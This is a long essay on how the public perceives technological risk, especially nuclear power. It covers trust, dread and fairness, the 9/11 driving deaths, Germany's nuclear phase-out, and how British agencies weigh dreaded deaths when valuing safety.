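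Technical experts like to compare hazards with familiar risks, but this can be worse than giving no comparison. Freudenburg and Rursch (1994, *The Risks of “Putting the Numbers in Context”*) gave people information about a hazardous waste incinerator and asked whether they would vote for it in a local referendum. People became slightly more willing to vote for it after a simple statistical summary, but slightly less willing after a comparison with the risks of smoking. The difference between the two messages was statistically significant.

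The result may not apply to reactors, because it concerns an incinerator and an especially provocative comparison: smokers choose to smoke, but neighbours don't choose an incinerator. It also may not apply to a comparison with hurricanes, which nobody chooses. But the executive summary also compared reactors with driving, which people choose to do, so the same objection arises. The National Academies warn that comparing voluntary with involuntary risks can create mistrust, perhaps because it looks like an attempt to change the subject.

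Plain information seems to do better. In the experiment by Finucane and colleagues, students rated nuclear risk lower after reading the low-risk text. But they gave those ratings minutes later, had no reactor planned nearby, and had heard no one argue the other side.

### How trust is lost

The AEC had given people good reasons not to trust it. It withheld the update that estimated 45,000 deaths for years, and released it in 1973 only after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue. It then sent Rasmussen to counter the bad publicity. Almost a year before the draft of his study came out, he told a congressional committee that he expected it to be fairly favourable to nuclear power.

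In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argues that distrust, rather than ignorance or irrationality, is at the centre of conflicts over risk, and that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In one study, 103 students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant in their community and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials lying to the government, had much larger effects than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The only good news with a large effect was that local people had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

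The items were not perfectly matched, because a lie is a dramatic event, while many of the good items described managers doing what one would hope they did anyway. But real events are unbalanced in the same way. A safe year at a plant produces no news and is much weaker evidence than an accident, as the example of the new power plant showed. The same arithmetic applies to suspicions about managers' honesty.

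The National Academies caution that advertising new reactors as "walkaway safe", as some developers do, rarely convinces doubters. A single accident at one of these reactors could also damage trust more than if nobody had made the promise. The academies also reject the idea that opponents simply need more facts. In the research they review, people who know more science are at best slightly more supportive, and they are often better at finding facts that fit what they already believe.

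### The safety goals of 1986

After Three Mile Island, the NRC returned to the question of how safe reactors should be. In 1986 it published two general goals: nuclear power should add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave these goals numerical form:

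- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The executive summary gives the yearly chance of accidental death as 1 in 1,600, so the first limit, 0.1% of that risk, is about 1 in 1.6 million a year. Many in the industry had argued for 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk.

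The NRC's safety goals also compare reactors with everyday risks, but the NRC uses the comparison to set targets for plants, and it counts cancers separately. The goals are not binding regulations, but they have influenced how the NRC decides whether safety improvements are worth their cost. Because the goals limit deaths, they do not directly account for evacuated land. They also treat many small accidents and one catastrophe alike if each person's risk is the same. A plant could meet both goals and still have most of the qualities that people dread.

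### Opinion since then

In mid-1970s polls, Americans either supported nuclear power or were undecided. According to the National Academies, opposition rose after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but each time opinion returned to a roughly even split over several years. Support has since grown. In March 2025, Gallup found that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, one point below the record high it measured in 2010. The Pew Research Center found that 59% wanted more nuclear plants in 2025, up from 43% in 2020, with increases among both Republicans and Democrats.

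Concern about energy supplies seems to have changed the debate over nuclear power in Europe. The German and Italian publics have traditionally opposed it, while the French supported it strongly after the 1973 oil crisis and then became less sure. The 2022 energy crisis led several governments to reconsider closing their plants. In Britain, successive governments have presented nuclear power as necessary for cutting carbon emissions, and researchers have described some people's attitude as "reluctant acceptance".

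The National Academies think that climate change may be having a similar effect on American liberals, but call the evidence speculative. If they are right, people have become more favourable to nuclear power without anyone persuading them that accidents are less likely. They may feel better about reactors in general and so rate them as less risky, as the affect heuristic predicts. Or they may think the risk is unchanged but now worth taking, which is closer to Starr's view. A poll that measures only support for nuclear power can't distinguish between these explanations.

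It also can't show how people would react to a particular plant. Support for a hypothetical reactor doesn't always make it easier to find a site for a real one, although people who live near some existing plants are more accepting than the general public.

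## Whether the public's judgements are errors

Officials who can't persuade the public still have to decide whose view of a risk to act on. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' views with the public's. Radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites were among the public's top five health concerns. The experts rated none of these as a high risk and did not rank the two nuclear ones at all. The public ranked indoor air pollution and radon last, but the experts rated both as high risks. The agency noted with concern that its budget seemed to follow the public's priorities rather than its own.

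Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, uses this comparison to argue that policy should generally follow the evidence, because ordinary people make many mistakes about risk. He draws on Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, who argued that the government spends heavily on small risks and neglects large ones. Breyer wanted a new body of risk specialists to redirect the spending. Sunstein thinks better priorities could save tens of thousands of lives, tens of billions of dollars, or both.

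At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden objected that Americans have no doubt that coal dust kills more people than reactors do, but they fear reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to suppose that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

### Deaths from avoiding a dreaded hazard

Biden's defence is harder to accept if people's fear leads them into greater danger. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argues that this happened after hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001. Air travel in the United States was 20% lower that October than a year earlier, and 12% lower in December. Before the attacks, Americans had been driving 0.9% more than the year before, and over the next twelve months this increase rose to about 3%. It was largest on rural interstate highways, which people use for long journeys,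 and it disappeared after a year.

To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month in 1996–2000. He added nine to each average because crashes earlier in 2001 had exceeded the average by that much. The twelve months after the attacks had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers he counts on the four flights.

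Extra driving probably can't account for all of the surplus fatal crashes. Americans were having roughly 36,000 fatal crashes a year, and the growth rate of driving had risen by about two percentage points. At the usual crash rate, two per cent more driving would cause about 720 more fatal crashes, or half of the surplus.

Su, Tran and colleagues, in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, doubted that Americans had driven more than expected after the September 11 attacks. They found no significant national increase in miles driven or road deaths. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, recount that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so growth of 2.9% in late 2001 looked normal. Road deaths did rise in the Northeast, where police also issued more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs.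 Su and colleagues concluded that stress from the attacks had made people drive worse.

Gigerenzer and a colleague answered in 2012 with figures for every state. In late 2001, monthly driving rose by an average of 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths rose more in states where driving had increased more. The stress explanation would also predict a larger rise in states closer to New York, but the figures did not show one. Some people therefore probably did die because they drove instead of flying, but the estimate of 1,595 deaths is too precise. Airport security had also become slower, which gave people a reason other than dread to drive. Gigerenzer warned that his method could not rule out every other explanation.

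Whether those drivers made a mistake depends on how dangerous they could reasonably think flying had become. Gigerenzer reports that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. A 300-mile drive would then be about 25 times as dangerous as the flight it replaced, so driving was safer only if flying had become more than 25 times as dangerous as before. That was a reasonable fear on 12 September, when nobody knew whether more hijackers were waiting, but it was much harder to defend the following summer.

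Similar fears had different effects in Spain and Britain. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed 191 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and road deaths fell too. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more cycling on the main roads. Cyclists had 214 more casualties (deaths and injuries) than expected in the second half of the year, while car casualties did not rise. Driving in central London is expensive and Spain has good public transport, so the harm done by avoiding a dreaded hazard depends a great deal on the alternatives.

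### Germany's reactors

A government can also avoid one hazard by accepting another. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that coal-fired power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. It estimated the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. There were about 1,100 of these deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

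In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year in 2022, still mostly from deaths. The figure of 1,100 comes from the earlier version, so it may be too high.

Even a much smaller number of deaths from pollution would be hard to justify by the accidents avoided. Suppose Germany closed ten reactors, and that each reactor melts down once in 10,000 years on average, which is roughly the worldwide record if Fukushima counts as one accident. The closures would prevent one meltdown every 1,000 years. If the extra pollution killed 300 people a year, that meltdown would have to kill more than 300,000 people for the closures to save lives overall.

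The deaths from running coal plants in place of closed reactors are better evidence of a harmful error than the American road deaths, because the net loss of life is too large for reasonable changes to the assumptions to eliminate. But the error may be more the government's than the public's. A voter who wanted the reactors closed didn't necessarily want coal plants to replace them, and the government could have closed coal plants first. Voters may also have had good reasons to object to reactors, though those reasons would have to outweigh a large loss of life.

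### Mistaken facts or different values

Slovic credits the public with a "rival rationality" because people consider qualities such as fairness and control, and he thinks experts and laypeople should respect each other's insight. Sunstein doubts that the surveys show this, since the researchers chose which qualities people rated. People may simply think that some hazards kill a great many people, and then rate those hazards badly on every scale.

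Sunstein also finds rankings that qualities such as dread and unfamiliarity don't seem to explain. In a survey of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth for risk and marijuana 85th, though people choose both. Pesticides ranked seventh and X-rays 30th. He thinks the likelier explanation is that people believe smoking kills many users and marijuana few, and that they see the benefits of X-rays but not those of pesticides.

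The idea about benefits comes from Howard Margolis, who uses the example of asbestos in New York's schools. Parents demanded its removal although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed schools for weeks, the parents changed their minds. Sunstein concludes that they had overlooked the drawbacks of removal. The story fits Fischhoff's view just as well, since he argues that people never accept or reject a risk without considering its benefits.

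Sunstein proposes settling the question by asking people how many deaths each hazard causes and checking whether their risk ratings follow their answers. The comparison in *Rating the Risks* supports neither side completely. Laypeople's ratings departed from their own estimates of deaths, but their expectation of a nuclear disaster is a factual belief, which can also be wrong.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

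Experts also make value judgements when they choose how to measure risk. Slovic and Weber list nine ways to express the risk of death from a chemical plant, including deaths per million people, deaths per ton produced and average loss of life expectancy. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a mine employs 10,000 people and ten of them die each year. After the owners bring in machines, 5,000 miners produce the same amount of coal and six die each year. Deaths per ton have fallen by 40%, but each remaining miner's risk has risen by 20%. The owners could correctly cite the first figure as evidence that the mine had become safer, while the miners' union could correctly cite the second as evidence that it had become more dangerous.

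Loss of life expectancy gives more weight to a child's death than to a pensioner's. A simple count of deaths weights them equally, and doesn't distinguish a sudden death from one that follows years of illness. Slovic and Weber point out that treating all deaths as equal is also a value judgement. It may be a good one, but an analyst can't defend it as merely technical.

A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose a landfill saves a million people $10 a year each, and gives each of its 1,000 neighbours an extra 1-in-2,000 chance of dying each year. It causes 0.5 expected deaths a year. If the government counts each death as a loss of $8 million, the landfill's yearly benefits are $10 million and its costs $4 million, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But each neighbour bears a yearly risk valued at $4,000 and saves at most $10.

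Economists often defend such a result by pointing out that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Fischhoff objects that the winners don't have to, and that the same people may lose repeatedly. He proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The landfill fails this test, but it would pass if its users paid each neighbour a little over $4,000 a year and the neighbours considered that enough. Almost $6 million of the benefit would remain.

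Taken literally, Fischhoff's rule would let one person block almost anything. Cars endanger people who never drive, and some of those people would refuse any payment to accept the risk. He allows for compromises, and thinks analysts could find out which exchanges most people would accept without asking everybody. He also insists that no analysis can replace an acceptable political process, because people legitimately care about how a decision is made as well as what is decided.

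Sunstein criticises Slovic but partly agrees with him. He calls experts "genuinely obtuse" if they look only at the number of lives at stake, and he would pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or fall mainly on children. They disagree mostly about whether the public's ratings reflect such concerns or mistakes about the facts.

### Risk and cultural commitments

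Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks both explanations miss something. According to his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), the dispute began with a later book in which Sunstein blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking. Sunstein wanted expert agencies, protected from political pressure, to have more power. In a blog post, Balkinization's *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan calls this view of the public the "irrational weigher" model, because it holds that people try to weigh risks and benefits but do it badly.

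Kahan proposes instead that people judge a hazard by what it means for the kind of society they want. Someone who distrusts large corporations may see a nuclear reactor as a symbol of their power, while someone who admires industry may see opposition to reactors as an attack on it. The two will disagree about how dangerous the reactor is, often without realizing why.

The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* reports that people with more scientific knowledge and skill with numbers are more polarised on risks that divide cultural groups. If poor reasoning caused these disputes, those people should agree more. Some of Slovic's findings also count against that explanation. White men rate most hazards as less risky than other Americans do, and about 30% of them account for the difference. These men tend to be richer, better educated and more conservative, and to reject the idea that technology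 is destroying nature. Training doesn't remove such differences, since female toxicologists in Britain rate risks higher than their male colleagues do.

Sunstein instead attributes divided opinion to group discussion. When like-minded people discuss a risk, they usually end up with a more extreme version of their initial view, partly because they hear mostly arguments for one side. He also points out that one person may rate a risk as 2 and another as 5 while both believe it kills one person in a million, so differences in ratings don't prove different beliefs about the facts. This is a fair criticism of the ratings. However, group discussion alone doesn't explain why people's views on unrelated hazards are correlated.

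Kahan, Slovic and Sunstein disagree more sharply about the political question of how government should treat the public's perceptions of risk. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue that a democracy can't simply dismiss these perceptions as faulty reasoning, because cultural outlooks shape both them and experts' assessments. Sunstein had already written in *The Laws of Fear* that government should respond to people's values but not to their errors. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) suggest that his best defence might instead be that leaving risk to cost-benefit experts keeps a divisive struggle between cultures out of the law.

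Kahan's theory is better at explaining why Americans disagree with one another than why nearly all the groups in the early surveys rated nuclear power badly on most scales. Two groups may disagree about how many people a reactor will kill because it symbolises different things to them, but at least one of them is still wrong.

### Testing each characteristic

Whether the public is mistaken depends on which part of its judgement is in question. The table applies three tests to six characteristics that people dislike in a hazard. "Full information" means knowing everything the experts know, including the limits of that knowledge.

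| Characteristic | Does the concern survive full information? | Do expected fatalities already count it? | Does it justify spending more per life saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary exposure | Often | No | Yes, if the risk is costly to avoid |
| Lack of control | Sometimes | Partly | Rarely on its own |
| Unfairness | Yes | No | Yes, though compensation may be better |
| Scientific uncertainty | Yes | Yes, if the analyst includes it | Not a second time |
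| Gut fear | In part | No | Yes for suffering, not for neglect of probability |
| Newness | Only as uncertainty | Yes, after updating | No, but it justifies investigation |

Sunstein would replace the word "voluntary" with two questions: do people know about the risk, and how hard or expensive is it for them to avoid? A commuter with no bus service has less choice about driving than the word "voluntary" suggests, while many shoppers can avoid pesticides if they pay more. Informed skiers have decided that the fun is worth the danger, but people who can't avoid polluted water have made no such decision. There is therefore a case for spending more to reduce risks that are hard or expensive to avoid, though this does not settle how much more. When the Environmental Protection Agency assessed limits on arsenic, it tried valuing the risk 7% more highly because exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable,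 whereas Starr's curves had implied a thousandfold difference in the risk people accept.

People sometimes take comfort in control they don't have. Gigerenzer notes that car passengers typically feel little fear, though they have little control over the car. Real control often lowers the death toll, so expected fatalities already reflect part of its benefit. For someone with no means of protection, such as a reactor's neighbour, lack of control means the risk is hard to avoid, so giving lack of control a separate weight would count the same complaint twice.

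Learning more about a risk can strengthen the objection that it is unfair. A landfill's neighbours, for example, may be angrier once they know how little they gain from it. *Bad Deaths* (Sunstein 1997) lists unfair distribution, unusual pain and suffering, and high costs to other people as the three grounds for giving some deaths special attention. But spending more on safety is not always the best remedy for unfairness. Neighbours who would rather have $4,000 than a safer landfill are better off with the money, although a child among them can't agree to the exchange.

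If the published fatality figure averages over everything that might be true, it already includes scientific uncertainty, and giving that uncertainty extra weight would count it twice. But if the experts have understated their uncertainty, as Rasmussen's team did, a sceptical public is correcting the figure. Spending on research, or on designs that engineers can easily change, may also have value beyond the immediate deaths it prevents.

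The public's gut fear reflects both reasons and mistakes. Sunstein complains that "dread" may mean little more than thinking a risk is serious, and suggests that it should refer to suffering before death. People who understood a painful cancer perfectly would still have reason to want to avoid it more than a sudden death. The Cato Institute's *Sunstein's Knowledge Problem* gives an example of a rule that costs $200 million a year and prevents 24 cancer deaths. At $8 million per death, the benefits are $192 million, but Sunstein would let an agency test a higher value because the deaths are from cancer. Raising the value by just over 4% would let the rule pass. Fear can also harm people who spend years expecting an illness they never get, and a count of deaths leaves this out. But paying almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance is hard to defend as concern about suffering,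 since the shock is equally painful but far less likely.

A death is no worse because the technology that caused it is new. A fully informed person would care about newness only because a new technology has a short record, and updating the fatality estimate after each accident already takes that into account. A new technology's first accident still deserves a more thorough investigation than another bus crash, because a flaw found early can be fixed in every plant built afterwards. But that is no reason to be lenient with familiar hazards such as coal smoke, which causes deaths that are just as serious.

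## Adding dread and unfamiliarity to a risk measure

Officials who decide that dread or unfairness deserves some weight still need a way to include it in their decisions. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a case that shows what can happen without one. A company wanted to build a liquefied natural gas terminal in the city of Oxnard, California. Consultants found that the risk to the community was very low, but they also reported that an extremely unlikely series of events could lead to the worst credible accident, which could kill up to 70,000 people. California then required the terminal to be away from any city, and the company had to change its plans.

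Lathrop thought that officials could use engineers' risk measures, but that these left out what the public cared about, while psychologists had identified those concerns without turning them into a usable measure. Some researchers have tried to combine all of these factors in one index. Others have looked at whether governments should pay more to prevent dreaded deaths. A more cautious approach is to leave the expected-fatality measure unchanged and report the public's concerns alongside it.

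### One index for several harms

In 1984, Fischhoff, Watson and Hope published a risk index for comparing energy technologies, which Slovic and colleagues describe. It covers deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, dread and unfamiliarity. An analyst gives each technology a score x for each component, gives each component a weight w for its importance, and adds up the results:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

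In this invented example, a risk measure scores deaths, dread and unfamiliarity from 0 to 100. Each point on the deaths scale stands for five deaths a year, so 500 deaths scores 100. The dread and unfamiliarity scores are survey ratings converted to the same scale.

| Technology | Deaths | Dread | Unfamiliarity | R with weights .5, .3, .2 | R with weights .4, .4, .2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 20 | 53 | 48 |
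| B | 10 | 90 | 80 | 48 | 56 |

For A, the first total is (.5 × 80) + (.3 × 30) + (.2 × 20) = 53. A is riskier with the first set of weights, and B is riskier with the second. If unfamiliarity keeps its weight of .2, the two technologies tie when deaths have a weight of about .46 and dread about .34. Each of those weights is only about .04 from its value in the first set, and two reasonable people could easily differ by more than that.

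The weights also determine how many deaths a point of dread counts for. With weights of .5 for deaths and .3 for dread, one point of dread counts as much as three deaths a year, so B's extra 60 points count as much as 180. With equal weights, they count as much as 300. Someone who chooses equal weights because they think dread is "about as important" as deaths may not realise that they have agreed to this trade-off.

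Even the choice of scale can reverse the order. If the analyst sets 1,000 deaths to score 100, A's score for deaths falls to 40 and B's to 5. With the original weights of .5, .3 and .2, A now totals 33 and B 45.5, although the technologies are as deadly as before and nobody's views have changed. People can choose sensible weights only if they know what the top and bottom of each scale stand for.

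Fischhoff, Watson and Hope found a similar problem when they applied their index to real energy technologies, because the technologies' ranking depended on what they counted as risk and how they weighted it. They were not trying to produce the correct definition of risk. Slovic and colleagues call the choice of a definition "a political act" and argue that scientists have no special insight into what society should value. They present the index as one input to a decision, alongside costs and benefits, and as a way to prompt open debate about the weights.

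This is a good reason to publish the weights, but publishing them brings back the political disputes that regulators hoped to avoid by using a single number. Lathrop points out that people seldom agree on the weights, so someone has to decide whose values to use and how to combine them. An analyst can use the formula to identify which questions to ask, but it doesn't make them easier to answer.

### When fairness conflicts with avoiding disasters

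A formula that counts only deaths can't account for some concerns, however the analyst adjusts it. Lathrop describes a result by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who tried to build a preference for fairness into such a formula. Keeney took fairness to mean that people's individual chances of dying should be as equal as possible.

Suppose a project endangers two people. Under one plan, the first person is certain to die and the second is safe. Under the other, each has a 50% chance of dying, independently of the other. Both plans have one expected death, but the second is fairer. It also has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing both. Let u(n) be the value of an outcome in which n people die. Preferring the second plan means:

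¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

which simplifies to:

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1)

So anyone who uses this formula and prefers the fairer plan must also prefer a 50% chance of two deaths to one certain death. With larger numbers, they would prefer a small chance of a disaster to a steady series of single deaths with the same expected total. Most people who want risks to be fair don't want that, and Lathrop notes that this preference conflicts with the public's general aversion to catastrophe.

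The index avoids this problem if fairness and catastrophe have separate scores. But adding the scores assumes that the effect of each component on the total doesn't depend on the others. A technology that could never hurt anyone would still get a high total if people dreaded it. That may be right if the dread itself makes people miserable, but it makes little sense if dread is in the index as a sign of how bad an accident would be.

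### Double counting and publicity

Because benefits lower people's ratings of dread and risk, Gregory and Mendelsohn describe the ratings as "net" judgements of whether something leaves people better or worse off. Suppose residents would rate a factory's risk at 60 if they ignored its jobs, but rate it at 50 because they value the jobs. An analyst who uses the 50 and also lists the jobs as a benefit counts the jobs twice. Gregory and Mendelsohn therefore consider it troublesome to use such ratings directly in an analysis that treats risks and benefits separately.

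Deaths can count twice as well, if people dread a technology partly because they think it kills many people.

Another objection is that anyone who can change the public's feelings can change the index. If a campaign raises technology A's dread score from 30 to 70, its total rises from 53 to 65 even though it kills no more people. A company could also use advertising to lower its technology's score. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that the promoters of a hazardous technology might do better to emphasise its benefits than to argue only that its risks are small. If such advertising worked, the index would fall, and the regulator would record a reduction in risk without anyone being safer.

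Analysts could avoid much of the effect of publicity on a risk measure by scoring what people dread instead of the dread itself. Publicity can't change how long victims suffer before they die, or how many neighbours are unable to move away. But this approach would leave out fear as a harm in its own right, so an analyst who wanted to include it would have to measure distress separately.

### Paying more to prevent a dreaded death

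Governments that put a monetary value on preventing a death can allow for dread by using a higher value for some causes. The usual value comes from asking people what they would pay to reduce their own risk slightly. If people would pay an average of £50 each to lower their yearly risk of death by 4 in 100,000, 100,000 people would pay £5 million to prevent four deaths, or £1.25 million per death. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), guidance for British officials, also gives £1.25 million as the value of preventing a road death in 2002. Most of that value came from surveys of this kind.

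In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) tried to measure how much more people dread some sudden deaths than others. They recruited 157 people, who met in groups of about four but answered the main questions individually. Each person chose between small increases in two risks, knowing how large the risks already were but not what caused them. The researchers later repeated the questions with the causes named.

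Suppose someone thinks that an extra 10-in-50-million risk of accident A is exactly as bad as an extra 10-in-50-million risk of accident B. On learning that B is a train crash and A is a pedestrian accident, the same person says that it would take an extra 20 in 50 million of A to be as bad as 10 of B. Then:

dread of B relative to A = (20 ÷ 10) ÷ (10 ÷ 10) = 2

Dividing by the first answer is meant to remove the effect of how common each accident is, so that only dread remains. These are some of the results, using geometric means:

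| Cause of death | Average yearly risk, per 50 million | Dread relative to a pedestrian accident |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in the home | 2,000 | 0.81 |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1.00 |
| Car accident | 1,400 | 1.40 and 1.67 (two groups) |
| Domestic fire | 400 | 1.45 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.88 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 5.80 |
| Train accident | 40 | 8.65 |

People dreaded murder more than any of these. The order broadly matched the one they gave when asked directly which deaths they feared most.

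The size of the premium is much less certain than the order. For train accidents compared with pedestrian accidents, the geometric mean was about 8.6, but the median was 3.1 and the ordinary average was 14,532. Leaving out the four highest and four lowest answers reduced the average to 185. A government that multiplied £1.25 million by these figures would value preventing a train death at about £3.9 million using the median and £231 million using the trimmed average.

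Chilton and colleagues have a good argument for the geometric mean. If one person dreads trains twice as much as roads and another dreads them half as much, their views should cancel out. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, whereas the ordinary average is 1.25. But these answers vary so widely that a sensible choice of average can't make up for it.

Most participants also answered in a way that is hard to defend. Of the 145 who gave usable answers, 112 tried to some extent to make the two risks equal. If the existing risks were 400 and 10 in 50 million, someone who followed this rule strictly would accept an extra 400 in 50 million on the smaller risk to avoid an extra 10 on the larger one, and so become more likely to die overall. Chilton and colleagues reply that the rule's effect cancels out if people use it both before and after they learn the causes, and 12 of the 13 people in a follow-up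 study said they had. That supports the comparison of dread, but people's use of the rule is still a reason not to base prices on their answers.

### Why the official value stayed the same

Despite the dread, an earlier survey by some of the same researchers had found that people put a slightly lower value on preventing deaths from train accidents and public fires than on preventing road deaths. Chilton and colleagues suggest that the rarity of these accidents offsets the dread. To illustrate this, they fitted a formula to the few valuations available:

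value of preventing a death = (£39.6 billion × yearly risk) + (£150,107 × dread)

For car accidents, with a risk of 1,400 in 50 million and dread of 1.67, the formula gives £1.11 million + £0.25 million = £1.36 million. For train accidents, it gives £0.03 million + £1.30 million = £1.33 million. The totals are almost the same, although nearly all of the value for trains comes from dread and most of the value for cars comes from how common car accidents are. The researchers admit they had very little data. The £1.89 million their article gives for fires in public places seems to be a misprint, since the formula gives £0.89 million.

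Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a report for HSE, the British safety regulator, therefore recommended valuing all the sudden deaths they had studied at the road figure, then £1.38 million. A single value is convenient, but this one relies on giving weight to how common an accident already is. With risks this small, that should hardly matter to someone who wants to stay alive. The researchers calculated that a person facing risks of 400 in 50 million and 10 in 50 million should treat an increase of 10 in 50 million in the larger risk as equivalent to an increase of about 10.0001 in 50 million in the smaller. An official who accepted dread as a good reason to spend more, but did not think rarity justified spending less, would have grounds for valuing train deaths more highly.

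Other evidence counts against a large premium, however. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002), in *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety*, found that the qualities that affect perceived risk also affected which safety programmes people wanted first, but the effect was much smaller than the differences in value that public policy already implied. In some cases, then, officials may have been allowing more for dread than the public wanted.

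### Cancer and blame

The 2007 report also covers a study that asked people to judge as citizens instead of thinking about their own safety. Participants chose between ways of preventing 10, 15, 25 or 50 deaths, which differed in the victims' ages, how long and how badly they would be ill, and who was most to blame. The researchers named the causes of death only in later questions, with examples such as train accidents, breast cancer, and cancers from asbestos and smoking.

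People gave priority to preventing deaths among those under 40, deaths that were not the victim's fault, and deaths after long suffering, especially three to five years of serious pain. They strongly favoured train passengers over car drivers, but the questions described the drivers as mainly responsible for their own deaths. When Chilton and colleagues calculated the result for drivers who were not to blame, preventing a train death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a driver's death. Much of the apparent concern about trains in particular may therefore be sympathy for blameless victims.

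In 2005 HSE was already valuing the prevention of a cancer death at twice the usual figure, according to HM Treasury. The Treasury told officials that, until better research was available, they should work out the multiple of the usual figure at which their decision would change and ask whether it was reasonable. That multiple would be only about 1.04 for the $200 million cancer rule that the Cato Institute discussed.

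HSE was using its multiple of two before the research it had commissioned on dreaded deaths was finished. The citizens' answers support spending more to prevent long and painful deaths, which is a reason to base the premium on suffering rather than on whether the disease is cancer. Some lung diseases also cause years of distress, and a premium for cancer alone would exclude them.

### Keeping the concerns separate

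The Treasury's guidance leaves most of the public's concerns out of the calculation. Officials commission an expert assessment of the risk, then assess public concern separately using six indicators based on the work of Fischhoff, Slovic and others. The indicators are familiarity, understanding, fairness, fear, control and trust in whoever manages the risk. Officials score each one from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most concern. A 5 for control means people feel that a risk has been imposed on them and that they can do nothing about it.

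The scores come from interviews, workshops, surveys and media coverage. The guidance recommends starting with open questions, because people may adopt whatever concerns an interviewer mentions first. It suggests giving people random photographs and asking them to sort these by relevance to the hazard, explaining their choices as they go. This can reveal associations that experts hadn't thought of.

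HM Treasury tells officials not to add up the six scores. The indicators overlap, so a single grievance could raise several of them. A total would also hide differences between groups and the reasons for their concern. Suppose a chemical plant scores 5 for trust and 1 for understanding, a new food additive scores 1 for trust and 5 for understanding, and their other scores are the same. Their totals are equal, but the plant may need an independent inspector, while the additive may need more research.

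Officials may still spend more than the usual value per death prevented if they publish their reasons. Acceptable reasons include regaining public trust, taking precautions against an uncertain danger, and preventing especially feared deaths. But officials should first look for a cheaper way to address the concern, such as better information or more public involvement. If people still want the expensive measure, officials can tell them what else the money could buy and ask again. Asking again is a sensible protection against fears raised by publicity, because people have to consider what they would give up.

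The guidance is less clear about who has the final say. Under it, officials should involve the public throughout, but people with the relevant technical knowledge should be the main judges of whether a concern is valid. Those experts can judge a claim that power lines cause cancer, but technical knowledge can't settle a complaint that one village carries the whole risk.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more structured way for groups to weigh such concerns, which Florig, Morgan and colleagues described in 2001. Experts prepare a summary sheet for each hazard with the same table of attributes, including expected deaths, the most deaths one event could cause, how well scientists understand the hazard, and how much control people have. Participants rank the hazards on their own, discuss them in groups and rank them again. They also weight the attributes, so the researchers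 can calculate a second ranking and compare it with the one people chose directly.

The team tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to pupils at an imaginary middle school. The direct and calculated rankings were fairly consistent. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings, though they did not always agree on which attributes mattered most. This can happen when hazards that are worse on one attribute are usually worse on the others. Technologies A and B would be a harder test, because one is much deadlier and the other is much more dreaded.

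### Whether people accept the decisions

None of this work has shown that the public becomes more willing to accept a hazardous technology when officials use a broader measure. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope only showed how to calculate such a measure. The surveys on dread measured what people want, but not how they react after a government changes its spending. The Carnegie Mellon participants were satisfied with their groups' decisions, but they were professionals ranking risks at a fictional school, so their decisions affected nobody.

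The Treasury's guidance states that involving the public can greatly improve acceptance, but gives no figures. Its main example is a public meeting in Birmingham in 2002 about the electromagnetic fields around power lines. The National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the government on radiation, asked attendees what they had valued about the meeting and used the lessons in its recommendations on exposure. That may well have improved the advice, but it doesn't show that anyone became happier to live near a power line.

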